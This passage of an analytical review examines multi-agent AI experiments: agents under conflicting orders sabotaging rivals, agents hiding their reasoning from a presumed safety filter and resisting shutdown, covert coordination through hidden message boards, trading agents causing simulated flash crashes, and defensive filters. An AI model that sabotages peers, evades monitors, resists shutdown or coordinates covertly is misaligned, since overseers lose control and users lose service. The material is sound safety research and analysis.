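All the models Anthropic tested quickly assumed that the other agents were impeding them on purpose. This was wrong at first, since each agent was only following its orders, but it soon became true as the agents retaliated. They disabled one another's accounts, disguised their own software and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down a rival's work. Once two such programs run against each other, the conflict can continue without either model making another decision.

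In the dispute over a timeout described earlier, each agent only reversed the other's last change, so the conflict did not escalate. Here the agents also added new defences and attacks, as rival states do in an escalation spiral. An instance of Mythos Preview considered removing the other agents' access, which it called "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues". It weighed that harm against an endless conflict that would make the service unusable, and so treated the expected damage from further fighting as a reason to end it by force.

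Like Payne's wargame, the study has no comparison with a fixed opponent, such as a program that restored the original code every ten minutes. Some of the aggression may therefore have come from a model's persistence in trying to finish its task, rather than from its interaction with the other agents.

### How the conflicts ended

In many episodes, one agent won by shutting the others out. In others, all but one gave up, all three agreed on a truce, or the conflict was still going when time ran out. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly reached a settlement within two hours, and 98 per cent of the 120 Mythos 5 episodes ended in a truce.

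The 98 per cent figure is based on final outcomes, and some of those truces came after one agent had locked the others out by force and later reversed this. Anthropic says that the Mythos models often locked out other agents before resolving the conflict productively. It concludes that more capable models do not necessarily coordinate better and may use force sooner. The final outcome does not measure the damage done before the truce, which would matter to someone who relied on the server.

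Many truces involved an apology. Agents removed their hostile code, explained in notes or in the project's change log that their instructions conflicted, and asked a person to step in. An instance of Opus 4.8 wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity," and admitted that it had behaved badly itself.

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents instead held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. The Rust agent proposed this because it expected to win, and in its private reasoning it warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents accepted the result and gave up their assignments.

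A commentary on the experiment, *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), objects that this contest settled the conflict by dropping two users' orders. At least two of the three orders had to fail anyway, since only one version could replace the program. The stronger objection is that the agents themselves chose which orders to drop, using a test that one of them had picked to favor its own side. Stopping to ask a person would also have ended the escalation and left the decision with the users.

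### A conflict that nobody staged

Anthropic deliberately gave the agents incompatible orders, so the results show how such conflicts develop and end, but not how often they occur. The company says something it had seen in real use inspired the experiment. The June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 describes a similar case from Anthropic's monitoring of its internal use. A fault in the setup sometimes placed agents that were solving mathematics problems in the same working directory, with shared files and a shared limit on how many requests they could make.

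Many of these agents shut down other agents that shared their resources and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. They gave new processes misleading names, started decoys and ran background programs to remove duplicates. Their orders did not conflict, so sharing a workspace was enough to cause this behavior.

Some of the agents also mistook their opponent for an automatic safety filter. They thought the filter was reading their reasoning and ending their processes when it found certain keywords, so they began disguising their wording. A conflict between agents had therefore led them to hide from oversight that was not involved in it.

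The system card describes this as the only such case found, and rates it rarer than behaviours that appeared in less than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs. That rate is low partly because few agents share a workspace by accident. The proportion of such accidents that lead to conflict would be more useful, but Anthropic does not give it.

Agents from another company, OpenAI, have shown the opposite problem, unwanted cooperation. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes how they attacked the AI company Hugging Face during cybersecurity tests. They used file names in a shared software store as a hidden message board, shared attack methods, and in at least one case justified continuing because their peers were doing it. This looks like feedback through imitation, but the board may have mostly attracted agents that were already inclined to join in. Anderson points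 out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat.

Anthropic tested only Claude models, and each conflict was between copies of the same one. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude. This should make identical mistakes less common, but the effect on conflict is harder to predict. Copies of a model may understand each other's motives and agree on a truce more easily, and a mixed group might fight for longer. The table of contents of Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 lists tests of how well agents work together, but no repeat of the conflict experiment.

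### When one agent has the decisive fact

Agents with a common goal can still fail to pool what they know. Anthropic tested this with a task that psychologists call a hidden profile. Four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and then voted. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, but other facts, each known to only one agent, should have decided the vote for the right one.

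A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100 per cent of the time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents were right in about 85 per cent of 400 episodes, and groups of the other models in 17 to 36 per cent. If each agent had tossed a coin, at least three of the four would have picked the right option 31 per cent of the time, so most models did about as badly as chance or worse.

The Mythos 5 result is evidence that discussion can work well in this task, where a single message could contain a fact that changed the answer. Without discussion, most agents would have had little reason to vote for the right option. In the debates described earlier, by contrast, agents could offer only their own reasoning and often conformed to a wrong majority.

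Anthropic compares the failures with those of human groups, in which people either withhold a fact that only they know or stop pressing it once the others agree. The published scores do not separate these two causes, but counting how often the decisive fact appeared in the discussion would. If agents never mention it, the error comes from the evidence they all started with, but if they mention it and then drop it, the error comes from the group's agreement.

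A companion experiment tested whether an agent can recognise an unreliable source. A listener made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the listener that a scout might lie. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85 per cent at higher lying rates, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent.

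These tasks call for opposite responses to a lone dissenter. The scout that keeps contradicting the others is the liar, but in the group decision the dissenter may be the only agent with the decisive fact. Anthropic points out that making agents more sceptical in general would improve one result and worsen the other. Agents need a way to judge each claim or the sender's record.

### Building a game and searching for flaws

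Agents also get in each other's way when their work has to fit together. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a browser-based text fantasy game. Some groups organised themselves, some had set roles, and some had one agent as chief executive. All the games were bad, and the way a group was organised made little difference.

The models differed mainly in how they handled the shared code. Agents propose changes through pull requests, which take effect when someone merges them. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but few were merged. Many conflicted with one another, and the agents abandoned them. The problem grew with group size, which is unsurprising, since 10 agents form 45 pairs that could conflict and 80 agents form 3,160.

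Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but largely by avoiding one another's files. This prevents conflicts, but it also prevents most of the collaboration. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and merged a high proportion of their changes.

Searching for security flaws suits a group better, because an agent that misses a flaw does not spoil anyone else's work. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to search 15 open-source software projects. The agents built their own tools, specialised in different kinds of flaws and reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent ruled on whether each flaw was real and new. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws. Agents that worked separately on assigned parts of the code found 21.

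| | Coordinated group | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per flaw | about 102,000 | about 310,000 |

The group therefore used about a third as many tokens per flaw. But roughly half of its findings were outside the core directories that Anthropic had confined the separate agents to. Within those directories, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. Much of the group's advantage may have come from its freedom to search where flaws were easiest to find, which agents could have had without a forum. Anderson expects coordination to matter more in real attacks, where agents working in parallel can do more before defenders respond and can tell each other what kind of flaw to look for.

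The two methods together found 275 flaws, only 12 of which appeared in both sets of results. The coordinated agents kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate. If each discovery had made the next one easier, the rate should have risen, unless the easiest flaws were running out at the same time.

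## Trading agents and the flash crash comparison

Traders affect each other through the price, whereas coding agents on one machine do so through shared files and bandwidth. Each sale lowers the price slightly for everyone else, and if that leads others to sell, it starts a feedback loop. The best-known example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell by about 9 per cent and recovered within the hour, long before language models could trade.

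### The sale of 75,000 contracts

The US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published the official report on the crash. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes that report at length and also analyzes every trade in the E-mini market, where the crash began. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. One contract was worth a little over $50,000.

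At 2:32 p.m. New York time, with prices already unsettled, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program set sales at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

The early buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell quickly and avoid holding much. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the 16 most active high-frequency accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, on that day or the three days before. They could not absorb an order of 75,000, so they resold what they had bought, often to one another. In one 14-second period, according to the official report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The regulators called this "hot-potato" trading.

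Other buyers were withdrawing. By 2:45:28, the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. Small sales now moved the price sharply. In testimony to the US Senate for CME, the exchange that ran the market, Duffy (2010) described a drop of 12.75 points, or more than 1 per cent, in about half a second, when traders sold only 1,100 contracts.

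The drop triggered an automatic safeguard that CME had designed for stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. If a run of such orders would push the price more than six points, the exchange pauses trading. The pause lasted five seconds, during which traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. The market then reopened with the same kind of auction that starts each trading day. Prices steadied and began to rise, and by 3:08 they had almost returned to their level before the drop.

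The mutual fund's program had sold only about 35,000 contracts when the pause began. According to the official report, the program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising quickly. Its selling alone cannot explain the collapse, because the market absorbed more of it once buyers had returned.

The pause applied only to the futures. Many individual shares still had few buyers, and between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below the shares' 2:40 level.

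### Loops that needed no intelligence

Each contract the selling program sold added to trading volume, as did each resale by the fast traders, and the program responded to the added volume by selling more in the next minute. If a contract changes hands m times within a minute, counting the first sale, the gain of this loop is 0.09 · m. With five trades per contract, the gain is 0.45, and total volume settles at about 1.8 times what it would have been without the program. The gain exceeds one only if each contract changes hands more than 11 times a minute. The loop probably made the program sell faster than the fund had expected, but it may not have been strong enough to run away by itself.

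The falling price created another feedback loop by triggering stop orders and driving buyers away, so the next sale lowered the price more. The five-second pause interrupted this loop and gave buyers time to place new orders. Prices began to recover immediately afterwards, though with only one such event, nobody can be sure they would not have recovered without the pause.

Most of these steps required no intelligence. The selling program multiplied a volume by 0.09, and a stop order only compares two prices. The fast traders did not need to panic either, since Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relation between price changes and their holdings did not change significantly as the market fell. The same behaviour had been harmless on the previous three days and became harmful when a very large seller arrived. In a 2011 version of the paper, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues concluded that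 the fast traders did not trigger the crash but that their responses made prices more volatile. Human judgement mattered more when buyers withdrew, because many firms' systems paused automatically and people then had to decide whether to resume trading.

More intelligent traders could therefore make such a crash less likely or more likely. They could stop the fall by recognising that a price is too low and buying, or make it worse by all selling in response to the same news or the same falling price.

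### The error that averaging cannot remove

Traders' individual mistakes do little harm to a market if they cancel out. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) calculate how much error remains when they don't. They split each trader's order into two parts. The first responds to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and pushes the price toward that value. The second, the residual, is everything else, such as a reaction to a recent trend or to the tone of a news report.

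Variance measures how widely the residuals spread around their average. If N traders have residuals with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of r, the variance of their combined residual is:

(1 − r) · σ² / N + r · σ²

Adding traders shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged, so a share r of the original variance remains however many traders join. In a panel of models, Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies an r of about 0.48.

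| Number of agents | Variance with independent residuals | Variance with r = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0105 | 0.0155 |
| 10 | 0.0021 | 0.0111 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.0100 |

Averaging over an unlimited number of these agents therefore reduces error about as much as averaging over two independent ones. Ross and colleagues also drew random groups of two to eight models and found that the groups' variance followed the formula. This adds little support for the formula, because the groups came from the same panel that supplied its values.

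Using different models only partly lowers the floor. Ross and colleagues further divide the residual into a part common to copies of one model, a part common to all traders, and individual noise. Traders share the second part when they read the same news, or when they run out of money at the same time because they started with the same amounts of cash and shares.

Suppose these parts have variances of 0.006, 0.004 and 0.011. A large group of copies of one model has a floor of 0.010. Dividing the group equally among five models with unrelated habits lowers the floor to 0.006/5 + 0.004, or 0.0052. Adding more models cannot bring it below 0.004, because they all read the same news.

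### Do better models agree more?

Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They averaged five answers per scenario and fitted a straight line relating each model's orders to the gap. They then compared the residuals, the part of the orders that the line did not explain, for all 21 pairs of models.

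Pairs of models with higher scores on general capability tests had more strongly correlated residuals. Capability and whether the two models came from the same company together accounted for 47.5 per cent of the variation in correlation among pairs using one capability measure, and 58 per cent using another. Ross and colleagues report that the relation with capability is very unlikely to be due to chance.

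Those probabilities make the evidence for the trend look stronger than it is, because the 21 pairs share seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so one unusual model affects more than a quarter of the data. The paper's list of models includes Llama-3.2-3B, which is much smaller than the others and scores far below them in human ratings of chat answers. Erratic orders from this model alone could have lowered six correlations and produced much of the trend. Repeating the analysis seven times, leaving out a different model each time, would test this.

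Correlation can also rise without raising the floor. Suppose two models share a residual with variance 0.010, and each adds random noise of its own with variance 0.020. Their correlation is 0.33. If better models have less noise, say 0.005, the correlation rises to 0.67, but the floor is still 0.010. Each trader would be more reliable, and the market would be no riskier. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the floor rises only if correlation increases by more than variance falls. They report the rise in correlation but not how the floor changes with capability, so this experiment does not fully support the claim in their title.

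Some of the shared residual may not be error. If two models both respond to analysts, or both stop buying when they run out of cash, the straight-line fit doesn't capture this and their residuals move together. Ross and colleagues say that a residual can reflect sound reasoning.

They also found no significant effect of two models coming from the same company, and concluded that buying models from more companies would not solve the main problem. But their list has eight models, two from each of four companies, so a panel of seven could include only three same-company pairs, which is too few to rule out an effect. The broader claim has better support from outside finance, where Kim and colleagues compared 71 models and found the same pattern across companies.

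### A market with good information, then bad

Ross and colleagues next placed language model traders in a simulated market for a single asset. The asset's true value started at $100, jumped to $120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and dropped to $90 after two-thirds. Each round, the traders saw the price, its recent history, their own holdings and a noisy estimate of the true value. They replaced increasing proportions of the random traders with copies of one model, and ran each combination five times.

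The price followed the true value more closely as the share of model traders rose. When all the traders were models, the remaining error depended on how strongly they responded to a gap between the price and the true value.

| Model | Order size per dollar of gap | Average pricing error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | $1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | $1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | $2.10 |

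The most capable of the three models left the largest error, apparently because it traded cautiously. With only three models, this result is only suggestive. The improvement over random traders is unsurprising, since the agents received an estimate of the correct price, which the random traders ignored.

The result reversed when the researchers had every agent read eight comments each round with the same false claim, that the estimate overstated the true value by 25 to 30 per cent. Pricing error then rose with the share of model traders, and in markets with only model traders it was five to seven times as high as in markets with only random traders. The share of orders that moved the price towards the true value fell from 100 per cent for all three models under mixed, neutral commentary to 68 per cent for Gemini, 54 per cent for Haiku and 42 per cent for Sonnet.

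The comments were unanimous in every round. They misinformed the agents and also told them to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment also measures how readily models follow instructions in the text they read. It used three runs per setting and small or mid-range models well behind the best available in September 2026. A stronger model might recognise eight identical claims without evidence as suspicious, or it might follow the instruction more consistently. Testing a stronger model with the same commentary but without the instruction to trade would help separate these possibilities.

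### Feedback or a shared mistake?

The market's own equation helps to classify this result. Each round, the price changes by a constant, δ, times the average order. If the average agent orders λ shares per dollar of gap, then:

new gap = (1 − δ · λ) · old gap − δ · average residual

This is the loop equation from the first section, with a gain of 1 − δλ. Traders who pursue the true value form a damping loop. If λ is 1.5 and δ is 0.2, the gain is 0.7, and a gap of $20 shrinks to $14, then $9.80, then $6.86.

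The false commentary changes the agents' target price. Agents that believe an asset worth $120 is worth 27.5 per cent less will trade towards $87. The feedback loop still damps, but around the wrong price, so the error levels off instead of growing without limit. The agents' errors are correlated because they all read the same text, and any one of them would have made the same mistake alone.

Ross and colleagues say that errors can compound over time in their market. Some feedback may have occurred, since the agents could see the price history and a falling price might have made the false story more convincing. But the published averages do not separate this feedback from the effect of the commentary. A simple test would be to remove the commentary halfway through a run. If the agents then pushed the price back to its true value, they had only shared a mistake, but if the price continued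 to fall, they were responding to one another.

### One headline and 400 agents

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, come closer to separating the two processes, because the three models they tested responded similarly to news but differently to prices. They first measured how GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash would trade a holding of 300 shares. Each model could buy, sell or hold in 108 market situations, each shown three times. Half the situations included an unsourced headline that regulators were investigating the company's accounts.

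DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the headline, and Luna sold 77 per cent of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole holding. They also read four hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three sold on a fake press release from 2000 about the technology company Emulex. DeepSeek and Gemini almost always sold on a 2013 tweet from the hacked Associated Press account and a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon, while Luna usually held and noted that the news needed confirmation.

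A model that recognises an old hoax may still be fooled by a new one. The 2013 tweet was about an attack on Barack Obama. When the tweet included his name, Gemini sold only 28 per cent of the time, and most of its other answers identified the hoax. When Wang and Saxena replaced his name with "the President", Gemini sold 96 per cent of the time.

Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading in a share worth $100. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, using the probabilities measured for its model. Value traders bought 80 shares per second for every dollar the price was below $100. Wang and Saxena ran each setting 50 times and counted a fall of at least 5 per cent as a flash crash.

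After the fake headline, DeepSeek agents caused a flash crash in 2 per cent of runs with 100 agents, 30 per cent with 150 and 92 per cent with 200. With 300 or more agents, all three models caused a crash in every run. In a typical run with 400 agents, the price fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes, much as prices did in the 2010 flash crash.

A simple calculation shows how much of the fall in price depends on feedback. The price stops falling when value traders buy shares as fast as others sell them, so the expected fall in dollars is the number of shares sold per second divided by 80.

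| Source of selling | Shares sold per second | Expected fall | Fall in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 shares over ten minutes | 200 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| 220,000 shares over five minutes | 733 | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 200 DeepSeek agents after the headline | 233 | 2.9% | At least 5% in 92% of runs |
| 400 DeepSeek agents after the headline | 467 | 5.8% | 9.6% on average |

Steady selling matches the calculation almost exactly. The agents cause larger falls because their sales arrive in blocks, and because the simulation makes each sale move the price up to five times as much when the price has been volatile. This rule creates a feedback loop like the one in 2010, when buyers withdrew as prices fell. Without it, 200 agents never caused a crash, but with 400 agents the shared decision to sell was enough to cause one in every run.

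The timing of the agents' decisions also mattered. When each agent decided on its own schedule, at intervals of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13 per cent of runs, but 600 did so in 97 per cent. Mixing all three models barely reduced crashes, because all three sell in response to the headline. A mixed group of 200 agents crashed the market in 92 per cent of runs, about as often as DeepSeek agents alone.

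In a version where the news was true and the share's value fell by 8 per cent, 400 agents still pushed the price 9.6 to 11.1 per cent below the new value.

### Selling because the price falls

Without a headline, the three models behaved differently. Luna did not trade. DeepSeek sold in 89 per cent of cases when the price had fallen by 6 per cent and its holding had lost money. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares, but sometimes sold if it was already losing money.

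Comparing Luna with DeepSeek provides a control that Payne's wargame lacked, because the market and the outside shock are the same and only the agents' response to the price differs. Wang and Saxena started with a sale of 220,000 shares, which lowers the price by 9.2 per cent without any agents. Adding 400 Luna agents made no difference, but adding 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall to 17.3 per cent, and 800 deepened it to 23.7 per cent. This is true feedback, because the DeepSeek agents sold in response to the falling price and their sales made it fall further.

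A minor fall can also become a crash. A slower sale of 120,000 shares lowers the price by only 2.6 per cent, but with 300 DeepSeek agents it led to a flash crash in 94 per cent of runs. Faster agents made the crash worse. When 400 DeepSeek agents made a decision every minute instead of every four, the larger sale led to a fall of 35.9 per cent, because they sold again after their own group had just lowered the price. Mixing models did help here, as equal numbers of all three reduced the fall from 17.3 per cent to 12.8 because a third of the agents ignored the price.

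The loop can also occur without a language model. Wang and Saxena also tested a fixed rule that sold an agent's shares once its loss reached 3 per cent. In 400 of 450 simulated shocks, the price fell by more than half, as each group of forced sales pushed more agents over their limit. Many of the small investors who sold at absurd prices in 2010 had used stop orders of the same kind.

How a model treats losses can therefore determine whether it slows a fall in prices or amplifies it. In an earlier simulation, *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.1 8B to choose between buying and selling for some of 1,000 traders, while ordinary rules set their prices. In real markets, shares near their all-time high tend to earn less afterwards, and the simulation reproduced this pattern where the rules alone did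 not. In separate tests, some models also sold winning shares more readily than losing ones, as people often do. That habit would slow a crash because traders would hold on to shares that had fallen, whereas DeepSeek's tendency to sell losing shares speeds it up.

Wang and Saxena's figures depend on only nine answers per situation. When they resampled those answers, the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents stayed between 15.8 and 18.1 per cent in most cases. Gemini's results were much less stable. With 800 agents, the slower sale led to a crash in anywhere from none to all of the runs. Wang and Saxena also replaced the measured probabilities with live calls to a model, but only for Luna after the fake headline. Crashes were just as common. Luna is the model that does not trade on price changes alone, so this test provides little evidence about the loop that DeepSeek creates.

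The agents were also simpler than a real trading system. They could not look for a second source before selling, and they sold everything in one order. When each agent split its sale into four orders, 200 agents no longer crashed the market, although 400 still did.

Ordinary tests of trading agents would usually miss such a loop. In *Agentic Trading*, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) identified 80 studies that tested agents' trades in backtests, simulations or live markets. A backtest replays past prices, so the agent's orders cannot change them. It can show whether one agent would have made money, but not what would happen if hundreds of agents followed the same strategy.

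People or other agents could also start these loops for profit. In Wang and Saxena's market, an attacker could bet on a price fall, post the fake headline and profit when other people's agents sell. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research on how well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who follow price trends.

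### No known real crash

There is no publicly known case of investigators tracing a real market crash to language model traders. All of Ross and colleagues' evidence comes from simulations, and Wang and Saxena use real hoaxes only as material for their own simulations. Warnings from the Bank of England and others are about what could happen.

Language model agents already trade with real money. According to Wang and Saxena, the brokerage Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts traded by agents by September 2026. That count does not measure how much money the accounts control or how similarly they trade. Wang and Saxena's basic market resembles the market for a thinly traded share. In a market five times as deep, a crash took about 1,500 agents. That is about 1 per cent of the Robinhood accounts, but the agents would all have to hold the same share and make the same decision within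 a few minutes. A crash in the shares of one of the largest companies would take many more agents.

Investigators would also find it hard to identify such a crash. Kirilenko and colleagues had confidential records that identified the account behind every trade, but they still had to use trading patterns to infer what kind of trader held each account. Records like these would not show which model an agent used, what instructions it had or what news it had read. Without that information, investigators could see that many accounts sold at once, but not whether their agents had reacted to the same headline or to each other's sales.

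## Stopping errors between agents: checks, structure and diversity

The trading agents that sold on a fake headline could not look for a second source first. In a team that exchanges messages, software can check for one before any agent acts on a claim. In the spread model used earlier, a remedy can lower the adoption probability β, raise the recovery rate δ, or change the message graph. Message filters mainly lower β, questions or reviews that send work back to its author mainly raise δ, and arranging agents in a hierarchy changes the graph.

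### Checking each claim before delivery

*From Spark to Fire* tests a filter that leaves the agents and their connections as they are. It intercepts every message and works through these steps:

1. A language model splits the message into single claims.
2. A smaller program compares each claim with a record of confirmed claims. It labels the claim green if it follows from the record, red if it contradicts the record, and yellow if neither is true.
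3. One of three policies applies to yellow claims. The light policy forwards them with a tag that marks them as uncertain. The balanced policy looks up only those from agents with wide influence, such as coordinators and summarisers. The strict policy looks up all of them.
4. A lookup searches a knowledge base and asks a language model for a ruling. True claims turn green and join the record, and false ones turn red. Undecided claims stay yellow and go on with a tag.
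5. If any claim is red, the filter withholds the whole message. It returns the red claims to the sender with the contrary evidence and an instruction to rewrite.
6. After a fixed number of failed rewrites, the filter deletes the red claims and delivers the rest.

Suppose a researcher agent writes that the team must analyse a set of income data and that the file has moved to a new server. The filter marks the first claim green because the task description is in the record. The second claim is false, but the filter marks it yellow because the record doesn't mention the file's location. Under the light policy, the programmer agent receives the false claim with a tag. The same happens under the balanced policy, except that the filter looks the claim up if the coordinator later repeats it. Under the strict policy, the filter finds the file's real location at once, marks the claim red and sends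 the message back to the researcher. If the researcher keeps repeating the claim, the programmer eventually gets the message without it.

### What the filter prevented and what it cost

Xie and colleagues tested the filter on three frameworks, planting one false claim per run. They stated some claims plainly and disguised others as company policy or an urgent security fix. They compared the filter with self-review by the sender, a guard called AGrail that replaces unsafe messages with a placeholder, and a check on which agent may act next.

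| Defence | Final product free of the claim | Same, disguised claims only | Free of the claim and usable | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 6% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
| AGrail | 79% | 69% | 11% | 19,900 | 99 |
| Check on routes | 76% | 68% | 16% | 13,300 | 65 |
| Filter, light | 89% | 86% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Filter, balanced | 93% | 90% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Filter, strict | 94% | 93% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 |

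Tokens and seconds are averages for runs with a usable, uninfected product.

The paper's headline result is that the filter prevents final infection in at least 89 per cent of runs. This figure is the average for the light policy, and it includes the plain claims, which seldom reached the final product even without a defence. The lowest rate was 58 per cent, for the light policy in LangGraph against claims disguised as policy. Against fake security fixes in LangGraph, all three policies prevented infection in 76.7 per cent of runs, so the extra lookups did not improve the result.

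AGrail's results show why usability matters. Replacing a message with a placeholder protects a team from the false claim in the message, but also removes everything else the team needed from it.

In a related test, runs without any defence used about 7,400 tokens and took 41 seconds. Compared with those runs, the light policy uses roughly three times as many tokens and the strict policy eight times as many.

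Xie and colleagues do not report how often the filter blocked true claims. The closest figure is the share of runs that ended uninfected but unusable, which averaged one or two percentage points and never exceeded 7.5. This leaves out true claims that were blocked until an agent rewrote them, which would slow a run without spoiling its output. In a separate test on claims labelled by people, the program that assigns the colours was right 71 per cent of the time. It wrongly gave green to 2.3 per cent of the claims that did not follow from the evidence, compared with 20.5 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. This trade-off is sensible because a claim wrongly marked green enters the record as fact, while one wrongly marked yellow leads at most to an extra lookup.

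The light policy works surprisingly well given that it involves no lookups. A new claim can join the record only if it follows from claims already there, so the protection depends heavily on what the record contains at the start. The tags probably contributed less, since Gong and colleagues found that labelling a message as unverified had no detectable effect on whether agents believed it. The researchers also built their own knowledge base for the lookups, and a real team may have no reference that covers the disputed claim.

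Detecting errors helped little when the filter did not act on them. With blocking and rewriting switched off, 3.1 per cent of runs stayed uninfected, against 2.2 per cent with no defence, although the checks still used 35,000 tokens. Teams without a filter can also fail to correct errors they notice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* analysed 95 failed runs and found that an agent noticed the deviation in about a third of them, but the response never removed it.

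### Slower spread or no spread?

Xie and colleagues also fitted their spread model to runs with and without the filter.

| Team | Defence | β | δ | Growth per round | Agents holding the claim at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (star) | None | 0.42 | 0.08 | 1.65 | 80% |
| | Light | 0.07 | 0 | 1.12 | 18% |
| | Strict | 0.04 | 0 | 1.07 | 4% |
| AutoGen (mesh) | None | 0.26 | 0.10 | 1.68 | 76% |
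| | Light | 0.05 | 0 | 1.15 | 17% |
| | Strict | 0.05 | 0 | 1.15 | 8% |

The filter was meant to lower adoption and speed up recovery, but in these fits it only lowers adoption, and recovery falls to zero. The growth factor per round therefore stays above one. At a factor of 1.12, the number of agents holding the claim would double about every six rounds, so a defence that works in a short task could fail in a long one. The zero recovery estimates may partly reflect a lack of data, because when few agents adopt a claim, there are few chances to see one drop it. Longer runs would show whether recovery is really zero.

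### Asking a question at the handoff

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) built AgentAsk, which reads each message as one agent hands it to another and decides whether to ask a short question first, and which of the two agents to ask. Unlike the filter, it has no record of facts, so the agents must find the mistake themselves once the question draws their attention to it.

The researchers sorted the errors in 824 logs of agent teams into four types. In 36.8 per cent of errors, a message contained a wrong value or fact. In 29.1 per cent it left out a necessary detail, and in 27.3 per cent a name or symbol had changed meaning. In the remaining 6.8 per cent, a task went to an agent with the wrong skills. The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen-3-4B, to imitate a stronger model's decisions about when to ask questions. Further training rewarded questions that resolved the problem and penalised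 asking too often.

In one example, a student reads a third of a 120-page book on Monday and a quarter of the remainder on Tuesday. An agent calculated the quarter from the whole book and was about to report 50 pages left. AgentAsk asked whether the quarter referred to the remainder, and the agent corrected its answer to 60.

Across four frameworks and five sets of mathematics, knowledge and programming tasks, AgentAsk raised average accuracy from 79.3 to 82.6 per cent. The 4.69-point gain in the paper's abstract comes from a version in which GPT-5 asked the questions. In the three frameworks with detailed figures, AgentAsk added 3 to 10 per cent to the cost and 3 to 19 per cent to the running time. The filter added far more, but the two results are not comparable because AgentAsk was tested on ordinary mistakes and the filter on planted claims. An agent that believes a planted claim can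 confirm it when asked.

Lin and colleagues report that one question resolved 82.5 per cent of the missing details but only 49.5 per cent of the mismatched skills. They count an error as resolved when AgentAsk does not ask again, so the answer may still be wrong. In another of their examples, an agent had correctly converted teaspoons of salt into cups before adding up the ingredients of a pizza. After AgentAsk questioned it, the agent added 26 cups and 8 teaspoons without converting the teaspoons and reported 34. The paper presents this as the corrected version.

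### Comparing the agents' reasoning

In *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring*, Sakib and Das (2026) propose checking for disagreement in the agents' reasoning before a team settles on an answer. Two agents answer separately, and a monitor measures how much their explanations differ in meaning. Each agent then reads the other's reasoning and revises its answer, and a third model makes the final choice.

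They tested the exchange with two small models from 2024, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, on 266 multiple-choice questions. Llama 3.2 was the judge.

| Subject | Phi-3: corrected / spoiled | Gemma-2: corrected / spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 20 / 1 | 5 / 2 |
| Machine learning | 6 / 2 | 4 / 2 |
| Networking | 11 / 3 | 5 / 6 |

Most of the gain went to the weaker model. Phi-3's overall accuracy rose from 83.1 to 94.7 per cent. Gemma-2 alone was already right 92.1 per cent of the time, compared with 94.0 per cent for the judge's final answers. The judge therefore got five more answers right out of 266, but this required several extra model calls. On networking, the judge did worse than Gemma-2 alone.

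The experiment tests the exchange of reasoning but not the monitor, because the agents revised their answers to every question. Sakib and Das also give no figures on how well the distance between explanations predicts a wrong answer. They did not test what happens when agents reconsider alone, although reconsidering alone accounted for much of the change in the debates described earlier.

### What hierarchy contributes

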